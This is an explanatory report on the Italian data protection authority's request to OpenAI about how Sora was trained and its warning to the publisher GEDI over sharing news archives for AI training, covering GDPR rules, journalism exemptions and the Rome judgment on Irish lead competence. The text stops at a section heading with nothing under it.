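# The Italian data protection authority's inquiries into OpenAI's Sora and GEDI's news archives

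## The Italian regulator, its powers and the rules at issue

On 8 March 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), asked the American artificial intelligence company OpenAI how it had trained Sora, a model that makes short videos from written prompts. OpenAI had 20 days to answer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Video-Making Service Faces EU Data Privacy Scrutiny* (2024). The request for information contained no specific accusation, as Insurance Journal (2024) noted. On 27 November the Garante formally warned GEDI, which publishes the newspapers la Repubblica and La Stampa, that passing its archives to OpenAI could break EU data protection law. GEDI replied that it had not yet handed anything over, as Tech Monitor reported.

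### The Garante and the ChatGPT block

The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, and the Italian Privacy Code, which settles the points that the GDPR leaves to each country. Parliament elects the Garante's four-member board. In an emergency, the board's president can act alone, and the board ratifies the measure afterwards.

Italy's general regulators for AI are AgID, the digital services agency, and ACN, the cybersecurity agency. The Garante would have only a limited market-surveillance role under the EU's AI Act, according to the draft decree on which it gave its opinion in July 2026 (Garante, 2026). Its authority over a model's training data comes from the GDPR and covers only personal data.

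On 2 February 2023 the president used the emergency procedure against Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, because the Garante saw concrete risks to children. The president used it against OpenAI eight weeks later. On 20 March a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports of the leak led the Garante to open an inquiry on its own initiative (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). OpenAI later notified 440 affected users in Italy.

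On 30 March the president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no suitable legal basis for processing it. It also objected that ChatGPT gave out false information about real people, and that OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages although its terms set a minimum of 13.

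Most accounts call this measure a block or ban on ChatGPT. The jurist Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, objected to that description because the Garante had limited the processing of data, not the service. Users in Italy would have noticed no difference, because OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for them without processing their data. But the distinction does reflect a limit on the Garante's power, since the authority rules on what a company does with personal data and has no general say over whether a product should exist.

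OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023). The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April the board agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

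OpenAI had to meet seven of the conditions by 30 April. It had to publish a notice explaining its training to everyone whose data it had used, including people who had never used ChatGPT, and show it to users before they registered. It had to give people in Italy online tools to object to the use of their data in training and to have false statements about them corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible. It had to stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and choose either consent or legitimate interest; if it chose legitimate interest, users had to be able to object. It also had to refuse access to anyone who gave an age under 18. The remaining conditions, which had later deadlines, were a plan for proper age checks and a publicity campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet telling Italians that OpenAI had probably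 collected their data.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. By then, the Garante had established that people who never used a product could have rights against its developer. It had not decided whether legitimate interest can justify training. It left the choice of legal basis to OpenAI but stated in its press release on the decision, *ChatGPT* (2023), that it kept the power to review that choice later.

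### The rules, applied to one news story

An invented example shows how the rules fit together. A newspaper names the owner of the town bakery and reports that police have arrested him for causing a crash while drunk. It quotes his lawyer, who says his client is in treatment for alcoholism. A court later acquits the owner, and the story stays in the newspaper's online archive.

Everything in the story about the baker is personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Leaving out his name would change little if the town has only one bakery. The information is still personal data after publication, because the GDPR covers public facts as well as private ones.

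The newspaper's publisher is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for doing so lawfully. If it shares its archive with an AI developer, it is responsible for that too. The developer becomes a controller in its own right once it decides to train a model on the stories.

Each of these uses needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person concerned, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. The newspaper can hold a subscriber's address because it needs the address to perform the subscription contract. The baker has no contract with the newspaper, and a contract between the publisher and a developer cannot serve as the basis for using his data, since he is not a party to it. Even a contract with the person concerned may not be enough. The Garante's *Relazione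 annuale 2024* (2025) describes a 2024 case about a platform that paid people for their data, in which the Garante held that a contract is not a legal basis where the data are what is being traded.

That usually leaves legitimate interest, which lets a controller use personal data without consent if it passes a three-part test. The publisher must have a lawful interest, such as offering readers a searchable archive, it must need the data for that purpose, and the baker's rights must not outweigh that interest. The last part depends partly on what he could reasonably expect to happen to the story. Most people in the news can foresee that an old report will be kept in an archive, but its use to train a commercial language model is much harder to foresee, at least for anyone who made the news before such models existed.

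Processing two parts of the story requires more than a legal basis. The baker's treatment is special-category data, which includes data on health, sex life, ethnic origin, beliefs and political opinions. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless one of its listed exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. One exception covers facts that people have manifestly made public themselves, but a newspaper's report about a person does not qualify merely because it was published. The baker's arrest is criminal-offence data. Article 10 allows only an official authority to control the processing of such data, unless EU or national law authorises someone else and provides safeguards.

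The baker must also be able to find out how his data are being used. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, as when a reporter interviews him. Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere, here from the police and the lawyer, and normally gives the controller at most a month to inform him. If contacting people would take disproportionate effort, the controller may instead protect them in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. A developer that receives millions of articles has Article 14 duties to nearly everyone mentioned in them.

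Article 21 gives him the right to object to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons related to his situation, such as his acquittal. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override his interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.

Before starting any data processing likely to put people at high risk, a controller must write an impact assessment under Article 35. In it, the controller describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. Large-scale use of special-category or criminal-offence data always requires an assessment. A publisher that plans to give an outside company access to decades of crime and court reporting would find it hard to argue that it doesn't need one.

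### What journalists may do that others may not

The newspaper could hardly have printed the story under these rules alone. Article 85 GDPR requires every EU country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to exempt journalism from parts of the GDPR where necessary. Italy's exemptions are in Articles 136 to 139 of the Privacy Code. Article 136 defines their scope, which includes journalism and other published expressions of thought. Article 137 allows people engaged in those activities to process even health and criminal-offence data without consent, provided they follow the profession's rules of conduct and use only information essential for reporting facts of public interest. The Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) treats this "essential information" test as a form of the GDPR's general rule that controllers should use no more data than they need.

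The Garante applies the test to each fact separately. Two newspapers reported that robbers had attacked a fairly well-known man in his car. The Garante accepted the reporting of what was stolen and where, but it prohibited further use of the man's name, which served no specific public interest, and reprimanded the publishers. In February 2025 it fined several publishers over details that could identify a young woman who had reported a sexual assault. Some of them have appealed, so the courts may still reach a different view of what can be published.

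Old news stories can also be protected from de-indexing. In November 2025 the Garante rejected a complaint against a publisher that had refused to de-index an article. Granting the request would have meant removing reports of lasting public interest that also concerned other people. The complainants kept the right to have the news updated, the remedy that would matter most to someone who had been acquitted.

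The exemption depends on why someone uses the facts. It covers the baker's story because the newspaper is informing the public, and it does not pass to whoever obtains a copy. An employer who copied the arrest into a file on job applicants could not rely on it. An AI developer that wants the story as training material for a commercial product is in much the same position. It needs its own legal basis and must separately satisfy Articles 9 and 10. The regulator warned GEDI because of this change of purpose.

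### The regulator's measures, from mildest to most severe

| Measure | What the Garante needs | If the recipient ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information, Article 58(1) | A matter within its duties; no suspicion of a breach | A fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Formal warning, Article 58(2)(a) | Planned processing that is likely to break the law | No penalty for the disregard itself, but every measure below is open if the processing goes ahead unlawfully |
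| Reprimand, Article 58(2)(b) | A breach | Nothing to obey; the breach counts against the controller in a later case |
| Order or ban, Article 58(2)(d), (f) and (g) | A breach or, for an emergency limit, urgent signs of one | A fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Fine, Articles 58(2)(i) and 83 | A breach, after notice of the charges and a chance to respond | The state can enforce payment unless a court suspends or annuls the fine |

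A request for information can lead to stronger measures, and a company that answers late or evasively gives the regulator a reason to take them. The Garante sent a request to the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, asking what personal data it collected, from which sources and on what legal basis, and what kind of information it used to train its AI system. On 30 January 2025, as Chiara notes, the Garante ordered a limit on DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data.

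A formal warning concerns future conduct. The warning to GEDI cited possible breaches of Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the GDPR and of its chapter on individual rights. The recipient may still proceed at its own risk, but it can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and Article 83 makes intent a factor in setting a fine. The Garante can also address a warning to the general public. In July 2025, after autopsy photographs of a murder victim appeared on a YouTube channel, it warned anyone who had obtained them that spreading them further would be unlawful.

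The Garante can combine measures, and their order in the table does not always match how severely they affect a company. Because the issue was new, the Garante reprimanded the platform that paid people for their data instead of fining it, but also banned it from any further use of the data acquired through those contracts. Such a ban may cost a business built on that data more than a fine would.

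The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a publicity campaign, and OpenAI ran it without first agreeing its content with the regulator. The Garante treated this as disobedience and made it one ground for a €15 million fine in November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the case already belonged to the Irish authority when the Garante imposed it.

A company that fails to write an impact assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for processing data without a legal basis, misusing special-category data or ignoring people's rights. Companies can challenge an order or a fine in the ordinary courts within 30 days, or 60 if they are based abroad.

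### Training and retrieval

An AI developer can use a newspaper archive for training or for retrieval, and the two raise different legal problems. Training uses the archive to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Any trace of the baker's story is then spread in small changes across a very large number of parameters, and the developer cannot easily remove it. Retrieval means looking up stored documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to summarise or cite. The story remains a separate document, which the developer can delete if the baker objects successfully. If the newspaper adds the acquittal and the developer refreshes its copy, the next answer can include it. The rights to correction, erasure and objection are therefore workable in retrieval but hard to honour after training, so the legal checks on training have to be made before it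 starts. Retrieval still needs a legal basis, because the developer receives and stores a copy of the archive, and a stranger who types in the baker's name may be told about his arrest.

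## Asking a developer how a model was trained: the Sora request

The Garante wrote to OpenAI about Sora after the model's training had begun, but it could still get answers before the product reached people in Italy. OpenAI had presented Sora on 15 February 2024 with a set of sample videos, but only invited testers and artists could use it. Without alleging a breach, the Garante was examining what Sora might mean for personal data in the EU, particularly in Italy, according to Pollina, who covered the request for Reuters. OpenAI had 20 days to respond, which ended on 28 March if counted from the announcement of the request on 8 March.

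### The questions, and what would answer them

*Sztuczna inteligencja* (2024), a notice from the Polish data protection authority (UODO), summarises the questions in detail. OpenAI has not published a reply, so the GDPR and the Garante's decisions in other cases are the only basis for inferring what would have satisfied it.

The Garante asked how OpenAI had trained the algorithm. A useful answer would set out the stages of training, the data used at each stage, the dates, and what OpenAI filtered out beforehand. The dates matter because a controller needs a legal basis before it starts processing personal data. An evasive answer would describe the model's design instead, as OpenAI's technical report of February 2024 largely does. The report explains how Sora learns to turn visual noise into video but leaves out implementation details. It does disclose that OpenAI used a second model to caption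 all the training videos. A caption that describes someone's appearance or surroundings is another record about that person, which a regulator would miss by asking only about the videos.

The Garante next asked what data OpenAI had collected and from which sources. It would need the names of datasets, suppliers and websites, with rough quantities and collection dates. Developers who avoid giving these details usually describe the data as "publicly available". That phrase describes how the developer could access a video, but doesn't specify who appears in it or whether they could have expected it to be used for training.

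In an interview published five days after the Garante's announcement, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had trained Sora on publicly available and licensed data. She said she was not sure whether this included YouTube videos and declined to give details. OpenAI later confirmed to the newspaper that the licensed data included content from the stock-image company Shutterstock.

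The Sora system card, a safety document that OpenAI published with the product in December 2024, gives a little more detail. It lists public data, mostly from standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls, proprietary data from partners such as Shutterstock's Pond5 library, and feedback from trainers, testers and employees. It does not name the websites or give quantities, so someone who had posted a video of a family party could not tell from it whether OpenAI had used the video.

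More specific answers are possible. In October 2025 the Garante published an information sheet about a large American social network that planned to train AI on its European users' data. According to the Garante's annual report for 2025, the sheet listed the data the company would use and the data it would exclude, which included private messages, payment details and salary information. It also linked to the tools for objecting, one of which people could use without an account. A company can describe its own users' posts more easily than data crawled from the web, but a developer that cannot say what it collected will also struggle to show that it had the right to collect it.

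The Garante also asked whether the training data were personal data. For a video model, they almost certainly are, since ordinary footage is full of recognisable people. A developer could check a random sample of clips and report what share shows an identifiable person, how it did the count, and whether it blurred or removed faces. Replying that the company does not try to identify anyone would be evasive, because the legal test is whether people are identifiable. Saying that the finished model stores no videos would not help either, because collecting them and training on them would still have been processing.

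On special-category data, the Garante named religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, genetic data, health, and sex life or orientation. Footage of a demonstration, a hospital ward or a church service can reveal several of these. A developer should say which categories it found in its sample, how well its filters remove them, and which Article 9 exception covers the rest. According to the system card, OpenAI filtered out the most explicit, violent or otherwise sensitive material, such as some hate symbols. This is content moderation, and a filter built for it would let through a clip of a patient in a waiting room, which is harmless to watch but may be health data in law. The Polish summary does not mention criminal-offence data, but anyone who reuses the questions should add it because footage of arrests is easy to find online.

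The question about availability helps to settle whether the GDPR applies, because the regulation covers a company outside the EU if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU. The Garante asked whether Sora was already public and whether OpenAI offered it in the EU or planned to. A full reply would include test users, access through other companies' products, and planned dates. An answer of "not currently available" would have been true in March 2024 but of little use to the Garante. OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024, but not in the EU until 28 February 2025.

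Finally, if OpenAI offered Sora in the EU or was going to, the Garante wanted to know whether its plans for informing users and non-users about the processing and its legal bases complied with the GDPR. A good answer would attach the notices, state where and when each group would see them, and give a legal basis for each purpose, supported by dated documents. The date was decisive in the ChatGPT case. The Garante held that OpenAI should have identified a legal basis by 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI relied on an impact assessment and a legitimate interests assessment produced in May and November 2023, but the Garante did not find them decisive, as Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) explains.

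A link to the privacy policy that account holders accept would not be enough for non-users, because someone filmed in the street has no reason to read it. In its April 2025 decision on the chatbot Replika, the Garante reasoned that people with no relationship to a developer could not reasonably expect it to use their data. It gave no weight to the research papers and articles the company had published beforehand, partly because the company then worked in a narrow, specialised field. The company has challenged the decision in court. OpenAI is far better known, but it would still be hard to argue that publishing a technical report informs the people in the training videos.

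### No published outcome

The Garante does not appear to have published a result. When its president presented the report on the previous year's work to parliament in July 2024, Business24's *AI Garante Privacy al Governo governance compete a noi* (2024) still listed the opening of the Sora inquiry among the Garante's interventions on AI. The Garante's annual report for 2024 has long chapters on AI and cross-border cases, but neither mentions Sora. Nor do the corresponding parts of the 2025 report or its press summary, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, has a single entry for the case in *Announced Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI's AI model Sora*, which records the March 2024 announcement with the status "under deliberation".

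The Garante's list of English-language press releases, its *Press room*, likewise includes the opening of the Sora inquiry and nothing later on Sora up to February 2026. This is weaker evidence, because the list is a selection and also omits the GEDI warning. But the Garante announced the end of its ChatGPT inquiry in a December 2024 press release, whose Italian heading includes the words for "closes the inquiry" (Garante Privacy, 2024), and it would be odd to announce the opening of the Sora inquiry but not its formal closure.

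The nearest thing to a later measure is a general warning about deepfakes from December 2025. The Garante warned that people and organisations may break the GDPR if they use AI services to generate content from real people's voices or images without a legal basis or without informing the people concerned. Its press summary names Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff as examples. The warning covers what users make with such services, not how OpenAI trained Sora.

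No published document shows what became of the inquiry. OpenAI's reply may have satisfied the Garante, or the Garante may have dropped the matter or sent the file to Ireland, as it did with part of the ChatGPT case. Without a known outcome, no one can cite the inquiry as approval of OpenAI's training or as a finding against the company.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, closing the app in April and ending developers' access in September. This makes new measures less urgent, but a controller is still responsible for past processing and for any training data it keeps or reuses in another model.

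### Why OpenAI's lead authority is in Ireland

A company that processes personal data across several EU countries would risk parallel investigations if every national authority could act alone. The GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule gives the main role to the authority in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. This lead authority investigates and drafts the decision, and the other authorities concerned can comment and object.

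A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and each national authority can act on its own territory. This allowed the Garante to block ChatGPT in 2023 and act against DeepSeek in 2025, though its power over DeepSeek was hard to use. It had to ask the Italian embassy in Beijing to deliver its order. The companies behind the service removed the app from Italian app stores but said they were technically unable to block access from Italy.

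OpenAI says it founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the ChatGPT data leak. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission told OpenAI that it formally recognised the subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. OpenAI presented Sora the same day. The Garante sent its Sora request 22 days later.

### The ChatGPT fine and the Rome judgment

The recognition came during the Garante's case on ChatGPT. The Garante had notified OpenAI of the charges on 26 January 2024 and adopted its decision, the *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), more than eight months after Ireland became the lead authority. Besides the breach over the publicity campaign, the Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak to it, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training, had informed people inadequately, and had no system for checking ages. In addition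 to the fine, it ordered a new six-month campaign.

The Garante knew that its competence was open to dispute, and it divided the alleged breaches into two groups. It sent Ireland the files on those that were still going on or being repeated. It kept those it considered completed before 15 February 2024, reasoning that who may punish a breach depends on the rules on competence in force when it happened. Failing to report the leak, for example, is a breach that is complete once the 72-hour deadline has passed.

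The Tribunale di Roma rejected the distinction on 18 March 2026 and annulled the whole decision. Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion about companies that acquire or move an EU establishment during a case. It came from the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate. According to the opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority. The Garante pointed to a paragraph stating that the opinion mainly concerns continuing breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The paragraph mentions continuing breaches because they last long enough for a company's circumstances to change. A case passes to the new authority unless a final decision has already been taken, and the Garante had not taken one by 15 February 2024.

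The judge also objected that the Garante's theory was impractical. An authority's competence is a preliminary question, but under this theory a court would have to examine the substance of each breach before deciding who was entitled to examine it. The answer would often be uncertain. For example, training without a legal basis could be a breach that ends with the training run, or one that continues for as long as the company uses the model. One case could also be split between two authorities, as this one was. The judge dismissed the argument about the law in force at the time as irrelevant, because the facts about OpenAI's establishment had changed but the law had not. Other national authorities with open cases against OpenAI had handed them to Ireland.

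This reasoning is persuasive on the text of the opinion and on legal certainty, but it lets a company take a case away from the authority that opened it by setting up in another EU country before the decision. The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that the 2023 investigations helped push OpenAI and other AI companies to establish themselves in Europe, in which case the Garante's intervention contributed to its own loss of competence.

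Irish practice is consistent with the judgment. Someone complained about OpenAI to the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023, four months before the recognition, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission still handled the complaint as the competent authority. It recorded an amicable resolution in May 2025 (*Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022*, 2025).

The judge listed the situations in which another authority may still act in a cross-border case:

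- The matter concerns only an establishment in that authority's country, or substantially affects people only there.
- The authority urgently needs to protect people and adopts provisional measures.
- The lead authority decides not to handle the case.

None of these applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI also had no company or permanent organisation in Italy. In two earlier cases, Italy's highest court had treated such a presence as a basis for the Garante's powers.

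The judge upheld OpenAI's first ground and so did not decide the other nine, which included whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI from the launch of ChatGPT, whether the company had a legal basis for training, and whether the fine was proportionate. The judge therefore neither upheld nor rejected the Garante's view that a legal basis must be in place and documented before training starts. The judgment is a first-instance decision by a single judge. Italian law allows no ordinary appeal in such cases, only a challenge on points of law before the Court of Cassation. Anyone relying on the judgment should first check whether the Garante has brought such a challenge.

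### What the judgment implies for Sora

No court has ruled on the Sora request, so its legal position can only be inferred. If the judgment is right, it looks nearly impossible for the Garante to fine OpenAI over Sora's training. The Garante opened its ChatGPT proceedings while it was still competent, but Ireland was the lead authority from the start of the Sora case. The theory of completed breaches would have given the Garante some basis for acting, since OpenAI must have done at least part of the training before it presented the model on 15 February, but the judge rejected that theory.

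The exceptions offer little help. Videos collected from around the world do not concern only people in Italy. Urgency would have been hard to show for a product that nobody in Italy could use, and provisional measures last three months at most. The remaining exception would apply only if Ireland had declined the case.

The request for information is harder to judge. The Rome judgment annulled a sanction, and the GDPR lets every authority ask questions within its duties. An authority may also need some facts, such as where a product is on offer, to find out whether a case is cross-border. But Article 56 makes the lead authority the company's only point of contact for cross-border processing, and the judge relied on that provision. The question about availability is therefore easier to defend than the detailed questions about training data, which the Garante could have asked through the Irish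 authority.

The Garante would have one argument left if OpenAI's American staff trained Sora without involving the Irish subsidiary. The one-stop-shop rule covers processing in the context of the activities of an EU establishment, so the Garante could say that the rule did not cover the training. The judge in Rome did not examine this point and treated the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment for the whole case.

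Going through the lead authority can produce results. In August 2024 the social network X suspended its use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok models, after the Irish authority brought urgent proceedings in the Irish High Court. Meta had paused a similar plan that June. When it revived the plan in 2025, the Irish authority shared Meta's documents with its counterparts, and the Garante proposed changes and then told Italians how to object. Someone who wants to know how a developer trained a model should therefore first establish which company in the group is the controller and whether, and where, it is based in the EU. If it is based in an EU country, a complaint to the Garante will normally end up with that country's authority.

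## Judging a transfer of newspaper archives: the warning to GEDI

When the Garante wrote to OpenAI about Sora, training had already begun and the company's lead data protection authority was in Ireland. GEDI is an Italian publisher, and the Garante warned it before it had transferred any data, giving reasons that other publishers can apply to their own contracts.

### The agreement

GEDI, then owned by Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company, concluded its agreement with OpenAI on 24 September 2024, and the two companies announced it two days later. The agreement covered Italian-language content from several publications, including la Repubblica and La Stampa. *The GEDI-OpenAI Case*, a MediaLaws legal commentary on the Garante's decision, identifies two purposes. ChatGPT users could search GEDI's news in real time and receive a summary written by OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI would use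 the content to train its algorithms and improve its services.

The announcement described the search service, promising ChatGPT users attributed quotes, content and links to GEDI's publications (OpenAI, 2024). It also said GEDI's journalism would improve the "relevance and accuracy" of OpenAI's products, but it did not mention training. Someone named in an old crime report could have read the whole announcement and expected only a new way of finding the article.

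### From press reports to decision no. 741

On the day of the announcement, the Garante said that it was closely monitoring OpenAI's agreements with the publishers GEDI and RCS MediaGroup, and that it might take more specific steps, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued GPDP statement on monitoring agreements between publishers and OpenAI* records. It then asked GEDI for information and received GEDI's impact assessment on 19 November. The Garante adopted decision no. 741 on 27 November and announced it on 29 November. The decision is document 10077129 on the Garante's website.

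DataGuidance's *Italy* lists the five companies that received the warning: Gedi News Network, Gedi Periodici e Servizi, Gedi Digital, Monet and Alfemminile. Other accounts name the parent company, GEDI Gruppo Editoriale. The difference matters when drafting such a contract, because each company that decides how to use its own articles needs its own legal basis for passing them on.

The Garante drew much of its case from GEDI's impact assessment, which showed that the articles contained special-category and criminal-offence data, that they would go to OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and that GEDI relied on its legitimate interest in carrying out journalistic activities as its legal basis. Publishers can expect the regulator to read these assessments and notice a weak legal basis.

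The Garante issued GEDI only a formal warning, so Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim ruling in GPDP investigation into agreements between GEDI Gruppo Editoriale* overstates the decision when it describes it as an order requiring GEDI to address the problems. But the Garante's press statement, quoted in Semeraro's *Italian watchdog warns publisher GEDI against sharing data with OpenAI*, mentioned possible sanctions if GEDI disclosed the personal data in its archive.

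### The objections

GEDI's only legal basis was legitimate interest, which does not lift the Article 9 ban on processing special-category data. It therefore also needed an exception for every article that revealed someone's health, beliefs or sex life. This is the Garante's strongest objection because it does not depend on weighing interests.

The Garante had taken the same view of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. It held that legitimate interest could not justify processing biometric data (Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues, 2025, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*). Article 9 does not distinguish between the two cases, although Clearview's was worse on the facts because biometric data were the core of its product, while sensitive details are scattered through a newspaper archive.

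None of the exceptions fits a whole archive. GEDI could not realistically obtain explicit consent from millions of people, and anyone who consented could later withdraw, perhaps after OpenAI had combined the data with other material. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, which a contract between two companies does not provide. The exception for facts that people have manifestly made public themselves would cover a politician's interview about her own beliefs, but not the baker's treatment in the earlier example.

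Criminal-offence data raise a separate problem under Article 10. News archives contain many reports of arrests, charges and trials, including cases that ended in acquittal. Unlike Article 9, Article 10 has no exception for consent, so even if everyone in the court reports agreed, GEDI would still need a law that allowed the transfer.

The Garante also questioned whether GEDI's interest in journalism could extend to OpenAI's plans. GEDI had presented the project as journalistic innovation, but the Garante replied that OpenAI does not engage in journalism and would train its systems without GEDI's participation or control. According to DataGuidance, the Garante found it was not clear enough how a legal basis for journalism could also justify sharing the articles with OpenAI, let alone OpenAI's training. This criticism leaves open whether GEDI could give a better explanation.

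The criticism is convincing for training. A model trained on la Repubblica might draft a contract or a school essay, neither of which informs the newspaper's readers. The criticism is less convincing for live search, because a service that answers a question about the news and links to the article helps a newspaper reach readers. GEDI weakened its position by using one justification for both purposes. It could have argued separately that search served its journalism and that training served a commercial interest. The law does not exclude commercial interests, but GEDI would then have had to show that its interest outweighed the rights of people who had never expected their stories to be used to train a chatbot.

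On transparency, the Garante cited Articles 13 and 14. A controller must inform people before using their data for a new purpose, so GEDI's website notice to readers would not have covered the deal. GEDI has no current address for most people in its archive, but where it obtained their data from others, it could argue for publishing a notice instead of contacting them individually. This is the easiest objection to meet, because a publisher of national newspapers is unusually well placed to publish such a notice.

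Finally, the Garante doubted that GEDI could guarantee people's rights, above all the right to object, because once OpenAI held the articles, people could exercise those rights only against OpenAI. If the baker objected before the transfer, GEDI could leave his story out, but afterwards it could only ask OpenAI to act.

GEDI could have pointed out that OpenAI would also be a controller, with its own duty to handle objections, and that the GDPR does not generally require a company that discloses data to guarantee everything the recipient does. But a company that relies on legitimate interest has to weigh the consequences for the people concerned, and the loss of an effective right to object counts heavily against the company. GEDI could have reduced the problem by publishing its plans and giving people several months to object before it sent any data.

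### An archive without sensitive data

If GEDI removed every article that contained special-category or criminal-offence data, the objections under Articles 9 and 10 would no longer apply. The objections about journalism, transparency and the right to object would remain, because they cover any personal data, including a report on the winner of a local gardening prize. GEDI could answer them with a clearer legal basis, a prominent notice and time for people to object, though the Garante might still decide that people's rights outweighed GEDI's interest in the deal.

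Removing the sensitive material would be difficult. Political opinions appear throughout a newspaper's politics pages, and MediaLaws points out that press photographs can reveal ethnic origin, religion or health. A search for medical words would miss a picture of someone leaving a cancer clinic. A publisher would have more success selecting safe material, such as recipes, market reports and technical guides, than cleaning a complete archive, but the selection would be worth less to an AI developer that wants broad coverage of Italian life.

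### Vetere and Blengino on the warning

In December 2024 the computer scientist Guido Vetere and the lawyer Carlo Blengino debated the case on a public Italian mailing list. Vetere thought the Garante had to issue the warning. He argued that newspapers publish sensitive facts under their right to report the news, and cannot pass them to someone with different aims unless the people concerned consent. In his view, this would hold even if OpenAI could correct false reports as quickly as a newspaper can.

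Vetere then distinguished training from retrieval. In training, he explained, a language model learns facts in the same way it learns to write, and the two kinds of knowledge end up more or less fused. For retrieval, the model only has to turn the passages it is given into good prose. Relatively small models can do that, and developers might be able to build them from data free of such problems. Vetere inferred from GEDI's statements that it wanted a retrieval service, for which OpenAI did not need to train on the archive. He noticed that OpenAI spoke more openly about putting good Italian data into its models, and suspected that GEDI simply wanted to earn money from its archive while OpenAI wanted legal cover.

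Blengino doubted that retrieval would solve the legal problem. OpenAI would still receive the articles, at least to convert them into the lists of numbers that a retrieval system uses to find relevant passages, and the companies would argue endlessly over who was responsible for what. Vetere answered that a separate small model could do the conversion. GEDI could presumably run such a model itself and send OpenAI only the passages needed for each answer. OpenAI would then receive far less data, but a passage about the baker's treatment would still be health data.

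Blengino's main argument was that any large newspaper archive contains data covered by Articles 9 and 10, which rules out legitimate interest. Since nobody could collect consent from everyone in the archive, he reasoned, no commercial developer could lawfully train on one, whether it bought the articles or copied them from the web. In his view, a restrictive reading of the GDPR is incompatible with large language models, and society should decide politically whether it wants the technology instead of using data protection law to stop it.

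Blengino also compared AI developers with search engines, which process sensitive data on an enormous scale too. After the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that Google was a controller, lawyers had to stretch the rules considerably to keep web search legal. Blengino believed they succeeded partly because nobody could realistically ban Google Search. The comparison is a better argument for allowing retrieval than for allowing training, because a search engine, like a retrieval service, can remove a single item when someone complains.

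Another participant disputed that the GDPR was incompatible with language models. He noted that companies have up to three months to respond to a request, so a developer could retrain its model four times a year without the data people had asked it to remove, and treat the expense as a cost of doing business. Retraining would make the right to erasure more workable, but the developer would still lack the Article 9 exception it needs before it first trains the model.

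Blengino's conclusion follows for a complete archive used to train a commercial model, at least on the Garante's reading of Article 9, but not for a careful selection of articles. The Garante said in its press statement that the sensitive data in newspaper archives "cannot be licensed without due care" for AI training, which implies that some transfers could be acceptable. It did not explain what due care would involve, and even a careful transfer would still need an exception where the law requires one.

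Blengino also disliked the word "licensed". A publisher can license its copyright in an article, but it does not own the facts about the people in it. He objected to deals like GEDI's for a different reason from the Garante's. He thought they created exclusive rights and economic barriers around information that ought to circulate. If he is right, a publisher could satisfy every data protection rule and still make a deal that is bad for the public.

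### The argument from the AI Act

MediaLaws supports the warning with a further argument based on Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act. At the time of the warning, this provision let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they protected the data and kept other parties from accessing them. MediaLaws argues that GEDI's agreement conflicts with the Act because ChatGPT is not inherently a high-risk system and the agreement would open sensitive data to third parties.

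Article 10(5) does not help GEDI, as MediaLaws says. OpenAI wanted the articles to improve its products in general, not to correct bias in a high-risk system. But GEDI did not breach Article 10(5) by failing to qualify for the permission it grants. The ban on sharing the data with others applies to a provider that uses that permission, and neither GEDI nor OpenAI was trying to. Without it, they remained subject to Article 9 of the GDPR.

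GEDI also could not have breached Article 10(5) in November 2024, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply. The Garante did not need to rely on that article, and cited only the GDPR in its warning.

### Why the Garante could act

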